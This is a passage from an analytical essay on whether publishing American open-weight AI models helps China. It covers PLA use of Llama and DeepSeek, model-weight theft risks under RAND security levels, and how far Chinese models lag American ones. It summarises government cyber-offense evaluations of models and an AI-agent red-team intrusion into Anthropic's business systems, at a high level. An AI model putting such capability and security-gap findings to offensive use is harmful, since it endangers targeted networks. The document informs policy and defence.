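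| Chinese-Alpaca-Plus-13B | Built on LLaMA for Chinese | 38.8 | 43.9 | 16.5 |
| Baichuan 1-13B | China | 52.4 | 51.6 | 11.6 |
| XVERSE-13B | China | 53.7 | 55.2 | 15.9 |
| Baichuan 2-13B | China | 58.1 | 59.2 | 17.1 |

C-Eval is a Chinese-language test with four possible answers to each question, so random guessing scores about 25%. LLaMA-13B scored barely higher. Extra training in Chinese raised its score by about ten points, but it remained well behind models that Chinese companies had trained from scratch. Even ChatGLM 2, a Chinese model with less than half as many weights, scored 51.7%, according to its developers. The gap was smaller in English, and there was hardly any in programming.

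A gap of almost 30 points is hard to dismiss, even though Baichuan was testing its own product against its rivals and exam scores don't measure usefulness to an intelligence analyst. By the time the ChatBIT paper appeared, the researchers could have built on a free Chinese model that was much better at Chinese. They may have begun in early 2023, when LLaMA was new and there were fewer alternatives, or they may have picked the model with the most tools and tutorials.

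On this evidence, LLaMA gave Chinese users a head start of at most about seven months in Chinese question-answering, from its release in February 2023 to the release of Baichuan 2 in September. The head start was probably shorter, since Baichuan 1 was already out by then. But if LLaMA's openness helped Chinese companies build their own models sooner, as Baichuan's remarks suggest, some of the benefit to China is included in the Chinese models' scores, which this estimate doesn't count.

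The comparison also includes no models above 13 billion weights, so it doesn't show whether Norinco had a Chinese alternative to Llama 2-70B. It doesn't cover Llama 3.1 either. The second reading seems right about ChatBIT, but it shouldn't be extended to every Llama model.

Someone with the ChatBIT data could test this directly and fairly cheaply by fine-tuning Baichuan 2-13B on it and putting the same questions to both models. If Baichuan did as well, then by June 2024 LLaMA had given the PLA nothing it didn't already have. The jamming and simulation work would need the same test with the best Chinese models of 2024. It would also help to know when each project began and whether any of the tools entered service, though the PLA is unlikely to disclose that.

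### The move to DeepSeek and Qwen

The PLA was already shopping for Chinese models when Reuters published the ChatBIT story. In October 2024 it sought Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network, according to procurement records in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) lists what the military asked for in 2026:

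- In January, servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May, a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on a network with no internet access, for developing software and AI agents.
- On 2 July, DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist doctors' decisions.
- On 10 July, DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

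DeepSeek seems to have been the turning point. Recorded Future judges that the PLA very likely adopted its models rapidly in early 2025. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents naming DeepSeek over six months, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. AVIC researchers experimented with Llama 2 in 2024, and a senior AVIC engineer said in 2025 that their team was using DeepSeek. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a military request for a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

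Procurement notices show what the military wants to buy, not whether it works. The House committees identified no live operation involving DeepSeek, and NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* notes that Reuters couldn't verify all of the tenders Jamestown had seen. Cheung and Lau themselves call adoption "nascent". PLA specialists complain that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms and that V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Police mostly use DeepSeek for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

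Still, the notices are better evidence than ChatBIT that an army can use open weights. Several are for models that run on the military's own network, which rules out most closed services. So the premise that published weights arrive in a usable form looks sound. But the PLA can now get such weights from Chinese companies.

The switch doesn't prove that the Chinese models were better. Beijing has been pressing organisations to buy Chinese technology, and the PLA has obvious reasons not to depend on an American supplier. A contractor could also use Llama without naming it in a public notice. Chinese developers can also offer the military direct help, which Meta wouldn't. The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the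 unit and Zhipu, but didn't say what the visitors discussed.

The committees' Republican chairmen used these findings to argue for keeping Chinese models out of American federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. That would restrict which models Americans run, but it wouldn't take DeepSeek away from the PLA, and neither would stopping Meta from publishing its models.

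Chinese military researchers also kept using closed American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Cheung, whose research also underlies much of the public evidence on ChatBIT and the DeepSeek tenders, collected many of them. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a model that monitors social media. Some papers in the review may not involve an American model. For example, Reuters names no American system in connection with a paper on shrinking an image-processing model to fit on a drone.

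Distilling a closed model can also expose the user's own secrets. According to AsiaOne, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which handles military intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model on GPT-3.5's summaries of software code. To get those summaries, they apparently had to send sensitive military code to an American company's model. If they had used a model with downloadable weights, they could have kept the code on their own computers.

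## The reply that China would steal the models anyway

In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known answer to the argument against American releases. Meta had just published Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion weights, and his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* explained why. He wrote that closing American models would not keep them from China, because America's adversaries are great at espionage and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". He added that most technology companies were far from operating in a way that would make such theft harder.

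Zuckerberg expected that if American companies published no models, a few big companies and America's adversaries would still have the leading ones, while startups, universities and small businesses would go without. On this view, China gets the models whether or not they are published, so withholding them mostly keeps them from Americans.

Marc Andreessen had made the espionage point more aggressively that March, in his quarrel with Khosla on X. He accepted the comparison with the Manhattan Project for the sake of argument and asked whether OpenAI's security matched it. He called the company "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" (Fortune, 2024) and concluded that the government must nationalise it at once. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he didn't want nationalisation and was attacking OpenAI's turn to closed development.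 Elon Musk agreed that a state could easily steal OpenAI's intellectual property.

Andreessen also wrote that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. He called this his assumption, offered no evidence for it, and didn't mention weights.

In a conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, transcribed in *Andreessen on Open Source AI* (2024), Andreessen used the ease of theft to defend open source in general. He argued that companies can't keep their code secret, so they should publish it and build it to stay secure even when attackers can read it. That is good advice for a lot of software, but it doesn't apply to model weights. A bank can publish the code of its login page because the secrets that matter are its customers' passwords, whereas a model's weights are themselves what is worth stealing, and they work equally well for anyone who has them.

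Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, revived the reply in 2026. According to *Ben Horowitz: Why Open Source AI Will Determine America’s Future* (2026), a summary of his remarks by their investment firm, a16z, secrecy "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. But nationality is poor evidence that someone would spy, and a job at Google doesn't by itself give anyone access to the weights.

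All of this concerns American releases and has no bearing on whether the United States should restrict Chinese open-weight models.

The reply holds only if China is likely to steal the models, and to steal them early, because a theft gains little if China would have matched the model a month later. China must get the complete model, in a form that the people who would have downloaded it can use. It must also steal each new model, because publication would still give it any it missed. In his letter, Zuckerberg argues mainly that theft is feasible.

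### The thumb drive

Zuckerberg is right that a large model can fit on a thumb drive, since shops sell them in one- and two-terabyte sizes. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so the 405 billion weights of the largest Llama 3.1 take up about 810 gigabytes. A model with 2.8 trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 1.4 terabytes. Llama is an odd example of a model to steal, since anyone can download it, and companies with closed models mostly don't say how large they are. But by RAND's figures, frontier models are in the same range.

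A file's size affects how easily a thief can carry it away, but only once they can reach it. Weights are also large compared with most secrets, which RAND thought in 2024 made theft easier to notice or prevent. A 1.4-terabyte file takes about three hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about 130 days if the developer limits the data leaving its protected systems to one megabit per second. Two thousand pages of plain text would take about a minute at that lower speed.

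Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed legitimate work. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started using them.

### How well developers can keep out a state

RAND's 2024 study defined the five security levels that the field usually uses to rate protection against model theft. Each level describes the attackers that a system could probably stop.

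| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Only the last two levels are much use against Beijing. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Nobody could then protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and the missing measures might take five years to develop. So when Zuckerberg wrote his letter, the best public study supported his claim that theft was feasible, at least for a state that made it a priority.

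RAND's 32 interviewees disagreed about how hard this would be to fix. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They agreed much more about amateurs and criminals, whose attacks are better known.

Security seems to have improved since then, but probably not enough to stop a determined state. Anthropic's security standard for its more dangerous models, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by states, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. The published standard therefore doesn't cover the kind of operation Zuckerberg had in mind.

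The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that some AI companies had committed to protecting their model weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI laboratories, estimated in the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight* that most frontier laboratories were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3 on RAND's scale, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. Thiergart stressed that this rough estimate was a personal guess, because the companies don't publish their security levels.

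Thiergart also helped to write the most ambitious plan for closing the gap, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It is a first draft, published in March on behalf of a non-profit task force that wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed but do not necessarily endorse it. The target suggests that the leading laboratories have not yet reached SL5.

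Much of this evidence comes from people who want laboratories to spend more on security, so they may lean towards pessimism. But a developer that was secure against states would have a strong commercial reason to say so, and Anthropic does not claim this in its standard. A determined Chinese operation against an American frontier laboratory in 2026 would probably have a good chance of stealing its models.

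### Known thefts and leaks

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

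Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the material described Google's chips, its data-centre hardware and the software that lets them train large models. The material was extremely valuable, but it was not model weights.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence didn't show that Ding intended or knew that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. In the ruling, quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Chhabria upheld the trade-secret convictions, which Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.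 So the case involved Chinese companies, but prosecutors didn't prove espionage for the Chinese state.

Zuckerberg could fairly point out that an unskilled thief kept stealing from one of the world's most sophisticated technology companies for most of a year. But the thief took documents, which are easier to steal than weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that a company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An engineer can remember a training technique and use it in a new job, but can't memorise a model's trillion weights.

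Stolen know-how could still matter a great deal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A Chinese laboratory that stole a year's worth of such methods could therefore get the performance from its chips that it would otherwise need nearly three times as many to reach. That would help China build its own models, and Google couldn't have stopped Ding from taking the documents by publishing or withholding its weights.

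In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology from an employee forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024. No one has reported that any weights were stolen. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI.

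Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo warning that the company needed to protect its weights and methods from Chinese espionage. By his account, which *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* summarises, he shared the memo with the board after a major security incident, and human resources told him his worry was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later dismissed him, so his account comes from one side of a dispute. It is evidence that OpenAI took the threat too lightly at the time, but not that China had stolen anything.

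Two incidents in October 2026 were alarming, but neither is a known theft of weights:

- The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and no link to the Chinese state has been established.
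- The security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. As eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports, Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that it had exposed no weights, source code or customer conversations. The intruders were Cathedral's researchers, not China.

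The Cathedral incident shows how quickly outsiders can get into part of a leading laboratory, but not that they could have reached the weights, which a sensible company stores separately from its salary records.

Weights have leaked, though. RAND counts one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. These are Meta's original LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders. Meta had shared LLaMA with researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak has a known connection to the Chinese state, but the military researchers who built ChatBIT may have used the leaked LLaMA. A public leak is worse than espionage in one respect, because it gives the model to everyone.

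### What the silence shows

No state is publicly known to have stolen frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft by anyone as of December 2025. The incidents of October 2026 don't change that, if the companies' accounts are right.

How reassuring this is depends on how often such thefts become public. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Skilled state hackers also tend to stay inside a system for years before anyone discovers them. A developer that discovered a theft might keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023, to avoid alarming its customers. But companies do sometimes disclose thefts. Google announced in 2010 that an attack from China had stolen some of its intellectual property.

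A calculation with invented numbers gives a sense of how little the silence proves. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that China has stolen a frontier model, and an 80% chance that such a theft would have stayed secret. Given that they have heard of no theft, their estimate should fall to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%.

That is a very small change, but silence is stronger evidence against Andreessen's picture of constant access. Ten separate thefts, each with an 80% chance of staying secret, would all stay secret only about 11% of the time. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that ten such thefts had happened should lower that to about 10%. The drop should be smaller if China could take all ten models through a single undetected intrusion, because only that intrusion would have to stay secret.

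In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). If the agencies are right, the companies probably didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, because with the weights they could have generated the answers themselves instead of going to so much trouble to extract them. China's intelligence services might have the weights and refuse to share them, which would fit both the silence and the distillation.

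There is no public basis for Andreessen's claim that China was already taking everything, and no good way to rule it out. A government with classified intelligence may know more. For everyone else, the case for expecting theft depends mostly on China's motive and the laboratories' weaknesses. Both are considerable, but neither is evidence that a theft has happened.

### Why a possible theft differs from a download

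Aschenbrenner accepts nearly everything Andreessen says about the laboratories but draws the opposite conclusion, that their bad security is a reason to improve it. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he complains that the laboratories compare their security with that of "random tech startups" rather than that of key national defence projects.

This is a good answer to anyone who treats theft as inevitable, but it is also compatible with publishing many of today's models, as long as the company is ready to protect the later ones. Aschenbrenner writes that nobody should care much if someone steals GPT-4. He wants the laboratories to be secure before they build something far more powerful. They would have to start early, because secure buildings and chips take years to design.

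Zuckerberg himself has begun to distinguish between models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). His reason was the risk from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and not that he had become more confident that American companies could keep out Chinese spies. But if some models are too dangerous to publish, the possibility of theft can't be a sufficient reason to publish every model.

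Theft is also usually slower than a download, because anyone can have a published model within hours, while spies may need months or years to reach a guarded one. But a laboratory may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, and a spy who is already inside could take it during that period. Publication would then give the spy's agency nothing new. The reply is strongest in this case, which requires the lasting access that Andreessen assumed.

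Someone who steals a model also has to hide it. If a Chinese company openly sold access to a stolen Claude, Anthropic could compare the two models' answers, and the company might lose its foreign customers and investors. It could also face American sanctions. In October 2026 the State Department used a 2023 law on trade-secret theft to sanction Ding's company, an investment firm called MiraclePlus and three related entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. These risks matter to Alibaba, though they may do little to deter an intelligence agency.

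Still, Chinese industry might gain more from a theft than this suggests. Beijing could quietly give a stolen model to a favoured laboratory, which could use that model's answers to train another that looked like the laboratory's own work. Each person who knew would increase the risk of exposure, so the laboratory would probably have to tell few people.

Publishing a model guarantees that China gets it, whereas theft, even if likely, might not happen. By the earlier formula for time given away, publication gives away no time only if China would otherwise be certain to steal the model immediately.

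Releasing the weights also gives the model to people who could never have stolen it. A laboratory at SL3 can probably keep its weights from crime syndicates even if Chinese intelligence can get in. This matters more to someone like Amodei, who worries about misuse by anyone, than to someone who worries only about the Chinese government.

### The price of strong security

Improving security is hard. The SL5 draft assumes an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people who have expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues would keep the models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would be kept in even more restricted enclaves within that network, each inside a single building.

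Those enclaves would be hard to work in. Staff would have to test and approve every piece of code before running it near the weights. Any large data transfer between buildings would have to use encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. One speculative workaround in the draft is to carry the training updates between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial AI chips still lack some of the protections they want, and that private companies may be unable to vet employees well enough without government help.

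Tighter security could also slow the research itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting know-how at the highest levels might mean restricting researchers' travel and communication. A laboratory that slowed its own progress by several months to protect a lead of several months would gain very little. The restrictions might still be worthwhile for a model that could automate AI research, where the lead could be worth much more. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems too high for an ordinary model in 2026, given how closely Chinese developers follow American ones, but it might be right for a model that could automate AI research.

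A company also has to choose between selling access to a model over the internet and keeping it on a network with no outside connection. The SL5 draft is mainly for laboratories close to fully automated AI research, whose models may be worth more for internal use than as products. SL5 is much harder to reach for the products companies sell today, and RAND's study called for new hardware to make it possible.

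Security that falls short of SL5 can still make theft less frequent. RAND estimated that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only rarely attempt top-priority operations, the most demanding kind. A laboratory at SL4 would stop most standard operations, so China would have to use a top-priority one to steal its models. It probably couldn't do that for every new model from every American developer. It might not need to, because one successful intrusion lasting years could give it several generations of the same company's models.

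## The reply that China would soon build equal models anyway

Even without stealing an American model, a Chinese laboratory may train one just as good. If that takes only a few months, keeping the American weights closed achieves little. This reply, like the one about theft, concerns American releases, but the evidence on it is much better because anyone can compare models that are on the market.

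Chinese models have matched each closed American model some time after its release. That lag is the best available measure of what withholding the weights achieves, since publishing them would have given China the same ability on the release date. In the earlier formula, the lag is an estimate of *m*, the time China would need without stealing the model.

### The size of the lag

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it 93 days behind the best closed models. Raschka used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that places models from different years on one scale. He measured the lag as the number of days since the release of the first publicly available closed model to score at least as high. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, that model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Amazon's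 Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The 93-day lag includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights, and it will grow daily until a better open-weight model appears. The more useful number here is the lag when the weights came out on 4 November, which was 64 days. If Anthropic had published Fable 5.1's weights at launch, China would have had that general level of ability about two months earlier. Two months is probably a slight overestimate, since Moonshot had announced its model in October. By the same method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025.

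Epoch AI's own index shows a slightly longer lag. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

CAISI, the American government's institute for testing AI models, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model, released in June, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. At hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's institute, AISI, found that open-weight models were also four months behind on short hacking tasks, but almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks.

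In July the two institutes tested Kimi K3 together. In one test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and asked it to build attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% for Kimi K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never built the most severe kind of attack, which lets a hacker run any program on the victim's machine, while the strongest models built one for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

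The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. No one was defending the simulated network during the test.

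Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August and is probably the best Chinese open-weight model for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that its scores matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

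Some press coverage made the lag sound shorter. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted the model with Dario Amodei's claim ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. But Amodei's claim was about hacking, and Kimi K3 was well behind in the governments' hacking test. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, but the October figure for hacking is at the low end of his range.

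### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far a model lags depend on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses another Artificial Analysis index and puts DeepSeek's V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put it about eight months behind.

| Test | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
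|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| British test, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| British test, simulated network attack | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
| American test, overall ability | about 8 months | about 6 months |

One likely reason is that developers can train models for public benchmarks, either on purpose or by accidentally including the questions in the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six months on public ones.

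CAISI found the same pattern in programming. On a public benchmark of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On a private benchmark, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's coding between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. That test may be harder in ways that suit American models, but its result is probably closer to what a new user would experience.

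Other benchmarks are too easy to show a gap. On three sets of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored between 95% and 100%. These scores don't show that China has caught up in mathematics.

Scores also depend on how much computing power a model uses to answer. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, all of Kimi K3's published scores came from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Fable or Sol would need. He estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

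Some testing choices make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the Chinese models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI tested the American models' abilities with some safeguards switched off, whereas the versions sold to customers refuse more requests.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag by how long a person would take to do the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, which Mozilla converts into 4.4 months of progress. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its result is close to Epoch AI's.

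A reasonable estimate is that, without access to an American open-weight model released today, China would take two to four months to match its general ability and four to seven months to match its hacking ability. If the private tests are more accurate, both ranges are too low.

### What the lag hides

Raschka notes that American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true American lead is probably longer than the measured one. This matters more for comparing the two countries than for deciding whether to publish, because a company can't give a model away before publishing it. Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. If the Chinese army already has one, an American release gives it less than the lag suggests.

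The lag would also be longer without whatever Chinese laboratories gained from distillation. Mowshowitz calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model was so far behind at hacking. Presumably the closed services refuse many hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. If so, the longer lag in hacking better reflects what Chinese laboratories can do unaided.

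### Which American releases would matter

When Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro had been publicly available to download for almost four weeks. A Chinese laboratory that wanted a strong general model did not need Ergo, so by the formula the release saved China no time. An American company would have to publish a better model than Kimi K3.1 Pro to raise the level of general capability available to China, and the American models that score higher are all closed.

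A model that is worse on average can still be the best at a particular task. The most worrying case is hacking, because Chinese models lag further in hacking than in general ability. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI made for cyber work. Publishing such a model could give China a better hacking tool even if Kimi K3.1 Pro were better at nearly everything else.

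The lag is also fairly long in visual reasoning. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. There may be less of a lead to give away in biology. The safety non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

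Small models need a separate comparison. Chinese military specialists have complained that DeepSeek's R1 is too large for small autonomous platforms. Those platforms need the best model that fits on them, so a small American model could be useful even if it were far below the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier's performance within a year. If the best small model were American, publishing it could give China something it lacked. The measurements above mostly compare the largest models, so they don't show how often this happens.

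The last exception is a model that scores below Kimi K3 but would still be useful to Moonshot. Developers pre-train a model on an enormous amount of text, then post-train it to be a useful assistant or agent. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 was further behind in pre-training than in post-training. An American model with excellent pre-training and mediocre post-training might therefore score below Kimi and still be valuable to Moonshot, whose engineers could do the post-training themselves. They could also learn from a new architecture, even if the model that used it was weaker.

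These exceptions give a company reason to compare its model with the best Chinese models of the same size in each dangerous field before publishing it. This would cost far less than training the model.

### Chips and the future of the lag

China's limited access to computing power is the main reason to expect the lag to last. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then made slower versions for the Chinese market, including the A800s that Baichuan used, and a year later the United States restricted those too.

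A frontier model trains for weeks or months on many thousands of chips. A laboratory with fewer or slower chips has to train a smaller model or wait longer, and it can test fewer ideas beforehand. Even after it matches an American model, it may be unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies to do research. The lag on benchmarks doesn't measure this difference, since running a benchmark takes few chips.

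This disadvantage is smaller if Chinese models need less computing power per answer, because China can then do more with the chips it has. Their lower prices may be a sign that they do. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a developer's price can differ from what it spends to run the model, and V4 Pro was much worse at the task.

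The difference in chips is much larger than the difference in models. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A rough calculation shows how long a lag this might produce. Suppose the best American model had 7.2 times as much computing power behind it as the best Chinese one. Better methods halve the power needed for a given level about every eight months, by the estimate for 2012 to 2023 that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report. Suppose also that China's own computing power doubles every nine months, which is how fast the world's new capacity is growing. Together, these would double what China can do about every 4.2 months, so it would match the American model after

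log₂(7.2) × 4.2 ≈ 12 months.

The measured lags are mostly well below that. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among several competing laboratories, so the gap in computing power behind any single model may be far smaller than sevenfold. Distillation also shortens the lag. Chinese engineers may also be good at working with less computing power. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, credited Moonshot with competing against OpenAI and Anthropic with "far, far fewer resources".

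On the same assumptions, smuggled chips that increased China's computing power by half would shorten the lag by about two and a half months. The same number of chips would shorten it less if China already had many more, so smuggling matters most when the controls otherwise work well. A laboratory probably can't easily combine small smuggled batches into one large training cluster, but it could use them to run a finished model. Laboratories can also get around the controls by renting chips in another country's data centres, a practice that Washington moved to restrict in November 2026.

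A shorter lag doesn't prove that China is catching up in ability, because faster efficiency gains can also shorten it. If better methods halved the required computing power every four months instead of every eight, the twelve-month lag would fall to about eight months, even though China's disadvantage in chips had not changed. American laboratories would use the same methods to move further ahead. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Kimi K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier models but that "the months are denser now".

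How much the lag has shrunk recently depends on how it is measured. AISI found that the lag in hacking was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 and had fallen to four to seven months by mid-2026. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months.

In June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended the trend on one index until open-weight models' lag reached zero, which gave the date in the title. On that day, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Doubleword's post also contained a better forecast. The lag averaged over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months for the whole period. It had shrunk from 15 months to one or two in coding but grown moderately on most other benchmarks.

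The benchmarks also change, because models eventually solve the old ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, divides the history of open models into eras and judges each by the benchmarks that mattered at the time. Long-term trends in the lag are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models released in the same year.

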